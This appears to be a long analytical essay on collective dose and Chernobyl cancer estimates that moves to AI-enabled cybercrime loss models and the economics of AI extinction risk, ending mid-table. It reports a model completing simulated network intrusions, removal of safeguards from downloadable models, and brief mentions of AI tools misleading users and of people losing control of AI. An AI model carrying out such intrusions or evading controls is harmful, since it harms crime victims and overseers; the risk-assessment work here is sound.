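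## Adding up tiny doses: Chernobyl and long-lived releases

Most of the dose that the NRC staff hoped filters would prevent would have reached people in small amounts, over years of living on lightly contaminated land. The staff added up those amounts and priced the total like any other collective dose. Critics object to this step when each dose is tiny and very many people are exposed. They have argued mainly about the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and about carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that the nuclear industry releases and that lasts for thousands of years.

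### Why estimates of Chernobyl deaths differ

Most published estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl lie between 4,000 and 40,000. Each is a collective dose multiplied by a risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2006), in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, made an estimate for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization. They covered 40 European countries with 570 million people. The average person there received about 0.5 mSv from the accident over 20 years, compared with about 20 mSv from natural sources. The collective dose was therefore:

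570,000,000 × 0.0005 Sv = 285,000 person-sievert

The risk models, based largely on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065, which is a risk of death of 5.6% per sievert.

Two later estimates are higher. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated about 27,000 deaths worldwide. TORCH-2016, a report by the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie that the anti-nuclear group WISE summarises, predicted 40,000 across Europe. The table compares these with two estimates that Cardis and colleagues published in 1996. The collective dose and risk per sievert for those two follow from the published averages and death counts.

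| Estimate | People counted | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Fatal cancers per person-Sv | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardis and colleagues, 1996 | 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 39,600 | 0.10 | 4,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues, 1996 | The same people and residents of other contaminated areas, about 6 million in all | 84,000 | 0.11 | 9,000 |
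| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | 570 million Europeans | 285,000 | 0.056 | 16,000 |
| Gronlund, 2011 | Europe, the rest of the Northern Hemisphere and clean-up workers | 465,000 | 0.057 | 27,000 |
| TORCH-2016 | Europe | 400,000 | 0.10 | 40,000 |

The number of people counted makes the biggest difference to the estimated death toll. The figure of 4,000 deaths became the best known after the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, published it in 2005. As Gronlund points out, people often quote it as the total for the whole accident, although it covers only those most exposed. Everyone else received much lower doses, but there were nearly a thousand times as many of them.

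Much of the remaining spread comes from the risk coefficient. TORCH-2016 used 10% per sievert, which is roughly the value without the ICRP's halving of the slope for low doses. With Gronlund's 5.7%, its 40,000 deaths would fall to about 23,000. Subtracting the 1996 figure of 9,000 from the 2006 figure of 16,000 doesn't give the toll in the rest of Europe, because the 1996 estimates also imply about 10% and the 2006 estimate, according to Gronlund, leaves out the clean-up workers.

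The dose estimates have changed too. In 1988, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) put the lifetime collective dose to the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe at 556,000 person-sievert. Its 2008 report implies 319,000. Gronlund used the later figure, which gives about 18,000 deaths in Europe, excluding clean-up workers. The 1988 figure would have given about 32,000. When she extends Cardis and colleagues' total from 2065 to a full lifetime, it comes to 17,000.

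Estimates that cover the same people with a similar risk coefficient therefore agree quite well, but an error in that coefficient would affect them all. Cardis and colleagues gave a 95% range of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths, and warned of further uncertainty because nobody knows the shape of the dose-response curve at doses as low as most Europeans received. If radiation causes no cancer below a few millisieverts, most of the 16,000 predicted deaths would not occur.

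Some estimates are far higher. A 2009 book by Yablokov, Nesterenko and Nesterenko put the toll at 212,000 to 245,000 deaths in Europe and 19,000 elsewhere. Gronlund did not use its estimate because she could not tell how they had compiled their material, some of which, they acknowledged, did not follow Western scientific protocols.

### Predicted deaths that nobody can find

One objection is that the predicted deaths will never show up in any data. Cardis and colleagues themselves thought national cancer statistics were unlikely ever to reveal the accident's effect. About a fifth of people die of cancer, so 570 million Europeans can expect roughly 114 million cancer deaths. Chance alone makes that total vary by about 10,700, its square root. The predicted 16,000 extra deaths are only one and a half times that variation, too few to distinguish from chance even if every cancer register were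 perfect and smoking habits stayed the same.

Without the accident, about 100,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would be expected to die of cancer, give or take about 320 by chance. An extra 4,000 deaths would therefore stand out clearly in a comparison with an identical population that had received no dose, but no such population exists. Cancer rates seemed to rise faster in the most contaminated regions, but Cardis and colleagues attributed this mainly to better diagnosis and registration. Cancer deaths rose among adults in Belarus and Ukraine, but so did deaths from other causes.

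Studies of smaller groups have had the same trouble. Parkin, Clayton and colleagues (1996), in *Childhood leukaemia in Europe after Chernobyl*, found a slight rise in childhood leukaemia between 1980 and 1991, but the places where it rose did not match the pattern of fallout. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a Ukrainian study of 360,700 people from contaminated areas, who received an average external dose of 22.4 mSv. The study found no overall excess of solid cancers by 2016. However, the linear model predicts only about 920 extra cancers in that group over a lifetime, using Gronlund's figure of 11.35% per sievert for all cancers, fatal or not. Registers had already recorded nearly 27,000 cancers, and by 2016 the researchers had data on fewer than half of the original group. Finding no excess was therefore close to what the model predicted and does little to test it.

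Thyroid cancer is the exception. Children drank milk containing iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, and thyroid cancer is normally very rare at that age. Gale (2026), in *Chernobyl at 40 years*, estimates about 7,000 excess cases among children and adolescents who lived near the site, a hundredfold increase, with fewer than ten deaths. Gronlund, using 2005 data, put the deaths at 15. World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice* reports that UNSCEAR accepts a rise like this as evidence of harm from radiation if there are enough cases to overcome statistical uncertainty.

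Gale, a doctor who treated Chernobyl victims in 1986, calls the larger projections "fundamentally unverifiable". He is right, but he concedes that failing to detect extra cancers does not prove there were none. Sumner and Gilmour argue that, on biological grounds, it is increasingly likely that any added dose adds some risk. If 16,000 people die early, the harm is real even if nobody can identify them. But if no observation could contradict a projection, the people who made it cannot find out that it is wrong.

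UNSCEAR's *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2012) distinguishes attributing observed cancers to radiation from inferring future risk. Attribution, as with the thyroid cancers, requires evidence that radiation caused them. An analyst can infer risk from a model even where observation is impossible, as with the 16,000 deaths.

### What studies of nuclear workers have found

Better evidence about low doses comes from nuclear workers, because their employers recorded each person's dose for decades. The largest pooled study, INWORKS, covers 309,932 workers in Britain, France and the United States, with 10.7 million person-years of follow-up. Researchers matched dose records to death certificates and compared death rates among workers with different cumulative doses, allowing ten years for a cancer to develop. The results published in 2023 included 28,089 deaths from solid cancers,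 which are all cancers except those of the blood and lymph systems.

The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. A typical worker receives far less than a gray, and the predicted rise at 100 milligray is about 5%. Doses below 100 milligray alone gave a slope roughly twice as steep, 112% per gray, with a wider interval of 45% to 180%. Below 20 milligray, the interval was wide enough to include no effect.

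If about a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, a 52% rise per gray adds roughly 10 percentage points of risk. This crude estimate is closer to the 10% per sievert in TORCH-2016 than to the 5.7% that Gronlund used. It does not support the view that official coefficients exaggerate the risk at the doses workers receive.

The main weakness of INWORKS is that employers did not record smoking. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, the extra cancers from smoking would look like a radiation effect. INWORKS tested this by leaving out lung cancer, which changed the result only modestly.

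The Million Person Study, an American project, aims to follow about a million workers and veterans from dozens of groups, and reconstructs the dose to particular organs. In one group, of about 135,000 nuclear power plant workers, the leukaemia death rate was about 15% higher at 100 milligray, with a lower bound barely above zero, but there was little sign of a rise in solid cancers. The solid cancer result conflicts with INWORKS less than it seems to, because a 5% rise is hard to distinguish from none in a group that size. Some American workers are also included in both projects.

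Neither study covers doses as low as those in most of Europe after Chernobyl. An average of 0.5 mSv is one-fortieth of the 20 milligray below which the INWORKS results became inconclusive, so any estimate at that level has to be extrapolated from higher doses. IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, says that epidemiology using collective dose allows low-dose risks to be "reliably predicted and quantified". The worker studies support that claim at 100 mSv but not at 0.5 mSv.

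### Carbon-14 and the number of centuries

After Chernobyl, the dispute was mostly about how many people to count, but for carbon-14 it is also about how many years. The isotope occurs naturally and has a half-life of 5,730 years. Reprocessing plants, which recover usable material from spent fuel, release more of it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *A Critical Review of the System of Radiation Protection* (2000) explains that carbon-14 spreads fairly evenly over much of the planet. The industry's releases give each person at most a tiny fraction of the natural background dose, but the exposure continues for thousands of years.

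An invented release shows how much depends on when the analyst stops adding. Suppose it gives each of 10 billion people an extra 0.00001 mSv in the first year, the population stays constant, and the dose falls only through radioactive decay. The collective dose over T years is:

S(T) = N × d₀ × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

Here N is the population, d₀ is the dose per person in the first year, and λ is the decay rate, ln 2 / 5,730, or about 0.000121 a year. The table uses a risk of 5% per sievert and the NRC's price of $520,000 per person-sievert.

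| Years added up | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Expected cases | Value at the NRC price, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 500 | $5 billion |
| 500 | 48,500 | 2,400 | $25 billion |
| 1,000 | 94,200 | 4,700 | $49 billion |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 29,000 | $302 billion |
| No end date | 827,000 | 41,300 | $430 billion |

The release is the same in every row, and someone who lives for 80 years after it receives at most 0.0008 mSv, an added risk of about 1 in 25 million. Yet the amount of money justified to prevent the release grows more than eightyfold from the first row to the last. Real carbon-14 behaves less simply because the deep ocean absorbs much of it, but the total still depends heavily on the end date.

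Critics say that such totals involve too much guesswork. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that nobody can predict people's habits over long periods, and that distant populations may differ from the Japanese survivors whose cancers provide the risk coefficients. Cancer may also be curable by then. These are good reasons to distrust the last rows of the table, but not to replace them with zero. Stopping at 100 years leaves out about 99% of the expected cases, many of which will affect people as real as those in the first century.

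Discounting has almost the same effect as a cut-off of about a century, but the analyst doesn't have to justify choosing one. At 3% a year, preventing the invented release is worth about $1.7 billion if the analysis has no end date, and 95% of that value comes from the first hundred years.

### Roger Clarke's "controllable dose"

In 1999 Roger Clarke, then chairman of the ICRP, proposed a system of protection that would not need these totals. He based it on the "controllable dose", the dose one person receives from a source that somebody can reasonably control. Koblinger (2000), in *Can we put aside the LNT dilemma*, says the proposal's two main points are the new term and the focus on the individual. Clarke's central principle was that if the risk to the most exposed person is trivial, the total risk is trivial too, however many people are exposed.

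If the principle holds, the hypothetical carbon-14 release does not need a table. In *The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection*, a memorandum that Clarke later presented, ICRP called the risk negligible when the most exposed person gets less than about 0.01 mSv a year, and saw no need for further regulation at that level. The hypothetical release would give a thousandth of that dose.

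The principle is hard to reconcile with the linear model, which the ICRP kept. At 5% per sievert, 0.01 mSv a year means a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. Across 10 billion people, that is 5,000 expected cases a year. Many people would agree that society need not act on such a risk because no individual has much to complain about. But this is an ethical judgment about how to add up small risks, and calling the total trivial hides that judgment.

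The number of sources also matters. A thousand sources that each give everyone 0.01 mSv a year would together give everyone 10 mSv a year, about four times the world average from natural background radiation. The memorandum partly acknowledges this. The ICRP once used collective dose to limit the build-up of long-lived material from a worldwide expansion of nuclear power, and the memorandum says the ICRP might have to bring back such a procedure if a major expansion happened. The American plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 is a step toward such an expansion.

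Clarke said he wanted a system that the public could understand more easily. The Health Physics Society's *Controllable Dose* (2000) supported much of the idea. The American society wanted standards that control each individual's dose regardless of how many people are exposed, and it opposed using collective dose to set them. It would not put a number on the risk from doses that, above background, were below 50 mSv in a year or 100 mSv in a lifetime. But it objected to Clarke's "trivial" level of a few hundredths of a millisievert because it thought a dose so low should not appear in a protection system at all.

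Fairlie and Sumner replied in *In defence of collective dose* (2000) that the linear model requires regulators to count very small doses. They criticised the practice of focusing on individual doses and excluding risks to society, and the reluctance to calculate total harm. They also defended collective dose on practical and legal grounds, because employers, government agencies and environmental impact statements already relied on it.

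Professional societies debated the proposal in Hiroshima in May 2000. According to IRPA's *Critical Issues and Alternative Approaches to Setting Radiation Protection Criteria* (2000), the meeting did not seek consensus, but speakers wanted the ICRP to fix weaknesses in the existing system before introducing a new one. They also asked for more thought about collective dose. Clarke said the next draft would probably not be titled "controllable dose". The term was dropped, but his emphasis on the individual remains in the dose constraints that now come before optimisation.

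### Who receives the dose, and when

A more durable criticism in Clarke's memorandum is that collective dose "aggregates information excessively". For Chernobyl, the 1996 estimate of 4,000 deaths among 600,000 people implies an average added risk of 1 in 150, while the estimate of 16,000 deaths among 570 million implies 1 in 36,000. Adding up the doses hides this difference, which a government needs to know when deciding where to offer medical checks or clean up soil.

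The ICRP had earlier tried to build the difference into the price itself with the beta term. It now proposed giving decision-makers a matrix showing how many people receive each level of dose and when, so that they can choose how to weight each cell. For the invented carbon-14 release, they could then give full weight to the first century and less to the tenth, and anyone could see the weights they had used.

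The Nuclear Energy Agency recommended the same thing for the public, under the name "disaggregation". But it thought this made cut-offs unnecessary, because there is no need to delete small and distant doses if the report of a release shows them separately. It was wary of the word "trivial", because people who live with a dose have often rejected that description from experts. It insisted that the total harm from many small doses still matters, as long as analysts state the uncertainty.

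For workers, it defended simply adding up the individual doses. An employer can keep each worker's dose low by splitting a job among more people, even if the changeovers and extra time in the radiation area raise the total. Looking only at individual doses would make this seem like an improvement, but the collective dose would show the increase. Companies can also use collective dose to compare one steam generator replacement with the next.

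### Ranking options and forecasting deaths

In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP accepted collective dose for comparing protection options but not for projecting cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the results are "biologically and statistically very uncertain". Analysts who use collective dose should state the range of doses and the period covered, and split a wide dose range into bands.

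The ICRP added that such calculations "were never intended", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. According to the memorandum, the ICRP had recommended cost-benefit analysis to answer the question "How much does it cost and how many lives are saved?" An operator could not answer that question without converting collective dose into deaths.

The ICRP's later guidance, by Harrison and colleagues, is a little more permissive. It allows analysts to predict possible health effects in particular circumstances, for example to judge whether a population needs medical follow-up, if they compare the result with ordinary rates of disease. It still calls case counts "more misleading than informative" for extremely low doses to very large populations.

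UNSCEAR took a similar position in its 2012 report. It advised against estimating health effects by multiplying very low doses, no higher than natural background, by large numbers of people. But it accepted that health authorities may need such projections to compare options, provided that they apply the method consistently, state the uncertainties and treat the cases as notional. The Breakthrough Institute's *'No Clinically Observable Effects' From Fukushima Radiation* quotes the advice alongside a claim that the linear model does not apply below 100 mSv. That claim goes much further than UNSCEAR, which was warning about uncertainty and had not found a threshold.

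Suppose one repair method gives a crew 2 person-sievert and another gives the same crew 1. Under the linear model, the expected harm is 2k for the first method and k for the second, where k is the risk per sievert. The second method therefore does half the expected harm whether k is 3% or 10%. Forecasting the number of cancers, however, requires knowing k, and any error in k produces a proportional error in the forecast.

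Ranking options by collective dose is reliable only if they spread the dose in a similar way. Otherwise, a threshold below which radiation does no harm could reverse the order, because the option with the lower collective dose might be the only one that exposes anybody to more than the threshold. The ventilation options in the ICRP's uranium mine example avoid this problem because the same 17 people receive the dose under each one.

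A ranking isn't enough to set a price per person-sievert, because the operator has to know how much harm a person-sievert does to decide whether avoiding it is worth $20,000 or $500,000. An alpha value derived from health risk therefore contains a forecast of that harm. If the true risk is half the assumed one, the price is twice what it should be. That error often makes no difference to the decision. For example, at the uranium mine, any alpha between zero and about $33,000 led to the same choice among the options that the dose limit allowed. But the error would change the $302 billion value of the invented carbon-14 release over 10,000 years, because that value depends directly on a risk that nobody has measured at that dose and on the lives of people who will be born thousands of years from now.

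## Expected losses from AI-enabled cybercrime

Cybercrime is the AI risk best suited to an expected-loss calculation, because its victims mostly lose money. A radiation dose, by contrast, can be expressed in money only after an analyst applies a risk coefficient and a value of a statistical life. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) includes an expected-loss calculation for cybercrime. The paper aims to provide a common measure for AI companies' safety rules, which use very different terms to define when a model becomes dangerous. For biological weapons, it counts casualties instead of dollars and finds too little evidence to quantify the risk.

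### Attempts, success rates and losses

For each type of crime, the expected loss in a year is:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average loss when it does. The harm that AI adds is the loss with AI minus the loss without it, summed over all types of crime:

ΔE[H] = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

In their main calculation, Anterola and colleagues kept the loss per crime fixed and let AI change the number of attempts and the success rate.

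The baseline is a world without AI, in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

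They divided the $500 billion among ten types of crime, then estimated what would change if anyone could use Claude Mythos Preview, a leading Anthropic model of spring 2026, through a public interface.

| Type of crime | Attempts a year without AI | Success rate without AI | Average loss | Loss without AI ($ billion) | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added loss ($ billion) |
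|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 80 | 20% | 12% | 19.20 |
| Low-skill malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 40 | 15% | 12% | 7.20 |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 85 | 15% | 20% | 15.00 |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 55 | 10% | 30% | 8.25 |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 100 | 10% | 60% | 12.00 |
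| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 50 | 10% | 60% | 6.00 |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 25 | 5% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 35 | 5% | 1% | 0.18 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 18 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.01 |
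| Total | | | | 500 | | | 67.90 |

In the first row, for example, AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed. The 1.92 million additional victims lose $10,000 each, or $19.2 billion altogether. Across all rows, the total increase of $67.9 billion is about 14% of the baseline. The first four rows, which cover frequent and fairly small crimes, contribute $49.65 billion (73%) of that increase.

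The 60% success rate against large firms comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in six of ten tries. An earlier evaluation recorded three of ten, which would reduce the total to $58.9 billion. The researchers also multiplied estimated success rates for the separate stages of an attack and got 8.4%, which would give a total of about $52 billion. They left the sevenfold difference between the two methods as an open question.

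A model that never completed the test would still add $49.9 billion in expected losses. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from the assumption that AI produces 10% to 20% more attempts at ordinary crime, not from the advanced capability that the test measures.

The total also counts only extra attempts. If the criminals behind the existing attempts also used AI and reached the higher success rates in the first six rows, the added loss would be about $164 billion.

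### Who can use the model

The added harm depends on how widely the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by an exposure factor, s, which is 1 for a public interface. They built the factor from the share of criminals who would get access, how much of the model's ability they could use and how quickly, the chance that nobody would notice, and an allowance for theft or leaks. The factor is 2 for models that anyone can download, because users can copy them and remove their safeguards. Under trusted access, in which the developer verifies its customers' identities, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for state agencies, which can pose as legitimate customers.

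| Who can use the model | Added loss if the baseline is $100 billion | Added loss if the baseline is $500 billion | Added loss if the baseline is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
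| Approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these figures with a reference line of $1 billion a year. All three kinds of open access exceed it whatever the baseline, and the two restricted kinds stay below it. To get under the line, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers present 1.5% as a target for auditors to test and do not claim that any company's access scheme meets it.

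### The allowance for AI-assisted defence

The $67.9 billion is a gross figure that does not subtract the losses AI helps defenders prevent. To test the effect of defensive AI, Anterola and colleagues reduced the losses in the first four rows, where they think it is most mature. A reduction of 25% lowers the total to $55.5 billion, 50% to $43.1 billion and 75% to $30.7 billion. Even if defenders stopped all of the added crime in those rows, $18.25 billion would remain, far above the reference line.

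This test counts only the crime that AI adds. The same tools would also protect people against the $500 billion of crime that would happen anyway. If defenders with access to the AI model cut those existing losses by 14%, the saving would offset the added $67.9 billion. If they cut them by 20%, public release would reduce cybercrime losses by about $32 billion a year. The calculation doesn't show which outcome is more likely, and the researchers describe a matching model of defence as necessary work. Until that model exists, the calculation supports the claim that public access helps criminals a lot, but not that it makes cybercrime worse overall.

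### Comparison with collective dose

In radiation protection, the monetary value of harm is collective dose × risk per sievert × value of a statistical life (VSL). The cyber calculation also multiplies an exposure, a probability and a value, then applies the exposure factor.

| Term | Radiation | AI-enabled cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Collective dose, which badges record for workers | Attempts a year, which nobody counts consistently |
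| Harm per unit of exposure | About 5% per sievert, extrapolated from people who received larger doses | Success rate, taken from a simulated test or from the researchers' judgement |
| Money per unit of harm | VSL, from wages and surveys | Average loss per crime, which the researchers chose so that the baseline adds up |
| Comparison case | The risk without the added dose | Crime in a world without AI |
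| Effect of protection | Lowers the collective dose | Lowers the exposure factor |

The first term differs most from its counterpart in radiation protection. Under the linear no-threshold model, every person-sievert does the same expected harm, but the expected harm of an attempted cybercrime depends on its type. In the baseline, the expected loss per attempt is $1,000 for phishing (10% of $10,000) and $1 billion for a national-scale compromise (10% of $10 billion). Analysts therefore have to convert each type into dollars before adding them up, and a single price per attempt would be meaningless.

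The money term is easier to obtain than a VSL but covers less. The $500 billion leaves out the fear and suffering that a survey-based VSL is meant to include, as well as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. But it includes defence spending, which the ICRP would have counted as X, the cost of protection, and not as Y, the cost of the remaining harm.

The calculation also lacks the ICRP's stopping rule. Anterola and colleagues compare the remaining harm with a fixed limit, as a regulator does with a dose limit, and do not estimate the cost of restricting access. By their figures, replacing filtered public access with access for approved customers only avoids about $39 billion of losses a year. Under the ICRP's approach, that would be worthwhile only if the combined benefits lost by everyone shut out were less than $39 billion a year, and nobody has made that comparison.

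### A yearly total and a limit for a single event

The $1 billion reference line comes from a California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a worldwide annual total. In the first four rows, AI adds about 2.4 million crimes with an average loss of roughly $21,000, so it would take nearly 50,000 of them to reach $1 billion.

Comparing the two is like adding up the doses of 1,000 people who each received 1 mSv and checking the total, 1 person-sievert, against the 50 mSv limit for one worker. The radiation system avoids this by applying limits to individuals and using collective dose to compare options.

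Forecast losses are 68 times the limit every year, but the same inputs imply at most a modest rise in the chance of the kind of single event the limit was written for. Only two types of crime, the disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have an average loss above $1 billion. For these, the table implies 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year, or about one every 380 years. Attacks through suppliers average $500 million and add about one success every three years, so some of those might also pass $1 billion.

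Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They use $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference and say that crossing it points to large aggregate exposure but does not imply that any single incident would be a catastrophe in the legal sense.

The small losses should still be counted. The case for counting them is stronger than it was for the tiny doses from Chernobyl, because someone who has lost $10,000 usually knows it, while nobody can tell whether 0.5 mSv harmed a particular person. The total should be compared with other totals, such as the yearly benefits of public access or the yearly cost of restricting it.

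### How the December 2025 models estimated the risk

Anterola and colleagues took the structure of their model, and some of its numbers, from work led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur committing invoice fraud to a state agency stealing defence secrets. For each, it estimates the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

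They first estimated the risk without AI. For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, the sum was:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues wrote down how they derived each input. To estimate the number of groups, for instance, they assumed 150 affiliated gangs for each of the three largest ransomware operators and 50 for each of five others, about 700 in total. They multiplied this by the rough share that had the right size, targets and methods, which gave ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. As a check, they calculated the ransom income their figures implied. Scaled up to all ransomware groups, it came to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that a blockchain analysis company recorded for 2024. They also tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention by secretly replacing three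 of twelve probabilities with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues had to link a model's test scores to the behaviour of criminals. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI ability). Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what each factor would be if criminals had a model that could do every task up to a given point in the ranking.

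Nine of the 43 invited security experts took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, and could revise these answers after a group discussion. Because one scenario required 50 estimates per person, they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the role of five experts, and one human expert checked the results. The researchers then drew repeatedly from everyone's ranges to get a distribution of total risk.

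With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur fraud. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. In their written reasons, the simulated experts mentioned AI tools that mislead their users and cause friction. The researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average even when the best guess hardly changed.

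The comparison between human and simulated experts is the best evidence on how far to trust the other eight scenarios. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

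Even within the simulated panel, the estimated yearly loss in the ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. By comparison, the NRC's low and high prices for a person-rem differ by a factor of three.

The benchmarks also went out of date quickly. The best model solved 55% of Cybench's tasks when the researchers ran their final simulations in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because its scores no longer distinguished between leading models. By contrast, a safety officer can still compare radiation doses from different decades, even though the ICRP has revised the weights used to calculate doses in sieverts.

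### Parameters without data

Almost every number in the July 2026 calculation is what the researchers call a prior, an estimate they adopted without data to test it. Only the $500 billion total, the test results and a few breach costs have outside sources. The researchers chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so raising one would mean lowering another. The dominance of small crimes is therefore an assumption, as they acknowledge. They cite no source for the exposure factors.

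Radiation protection has also used invented numbers, such as the NRC's interim $1,000 per person-rem and the ICRP's beta values. But those were prices, which express what an organisation is willing to pay, so no measurement could show them to be wrong. By contrast, the number of phishing attempts and the share of criminals who get past an identity check are measurable. AI researchers also have no agency from which to borrow a risk coefficient, whereas the NRC did. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field, which they attribute to the speed of technological change.

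The gross figure for public access is 68 times the reference line, and no plausible change to a single input would bring it below the line. For trusted access, which is limited to approved customers, one wrong guess could reverse the result. The researchers assume that trusted access removes 99.5% of the exposure from the second-lowest tier of criminals, who are behind the email fraud and the ransomware against smaller firms. If it removed only 95%, the added loss would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.4 billion, which is above the line. Anterola and colleagues therefore limit their strong claims to public access and describe the result for trusted access as sensitive to their assumptions. Yet a developer most needs an answer for trusted access, because it has to decide how strict its customer checks should be.

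They also don't base their proposed safety threshold on the dollar figure. A company would have to add safeguards once its model completed the simulated intrusion at a rate distinguishable from zero, and they say this rule would stand even if the loss estimates changed.

Murray and colleagues make the general case for putting numbers on AI risk anyway. Rules based only on what a model can do don't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. Aviation regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nuclear engineers have long relied on expert estimates where they lack accident data. Published numbers also let critics identify exactly which input they reject. The December 2025 report nevertheless advises against using its figures directly for decisions, and recommends them mainly for comparing risks and setting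 priorities.

The argument about criticism is the strongest, and the July 2026 calculation supports it. Because the inputs are public, anyone can find that the result depends on ordinary crime, or that it counts no benefit to existing victims. A statement that AI "significantly" increases cyber risk would not have revealed either.

The researchers also argue that a numerical forecast can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that does not happen, they know they have to revise it. That holds for a tenfold rise, but the increase in the July 2026 calculation is 14%, on a baseline whose confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Like the 16,000 deaths predicted for Chernobyl, an increase of that size could be real without showing up in global estimates. Complaints to the police might reveal it sooner, because the FBI publishes a total each year, but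 that total also depends on the share of victims who report.

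## The value of reducing extinction risk from AI

Cybercrime losses are already measured in dollars, but human extinction has no market price. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, either because somebody uses it to build a weapon or because people lose control of it. Economists have valued that harm much as regulators value the harm from radiation, by multiplying the risk of death by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

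### Charles Jones's calculation

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million per statistical life that American agencies use. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That $100,000 is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States, about $85,000. But it pays for the rest of a person's life, so Jones, a Stanford economist, spreads it over the years before the danger arrives. He concludes that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5% to 10% of their income each year to remove it. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

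The short calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's full model drops that assumption. People divide their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, humanity dies out with probability δ(x). People choose x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts the future. The risk falls with spending:

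δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how fast spending removes it. Jones chooses α by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent one entire year's GDP on safety.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
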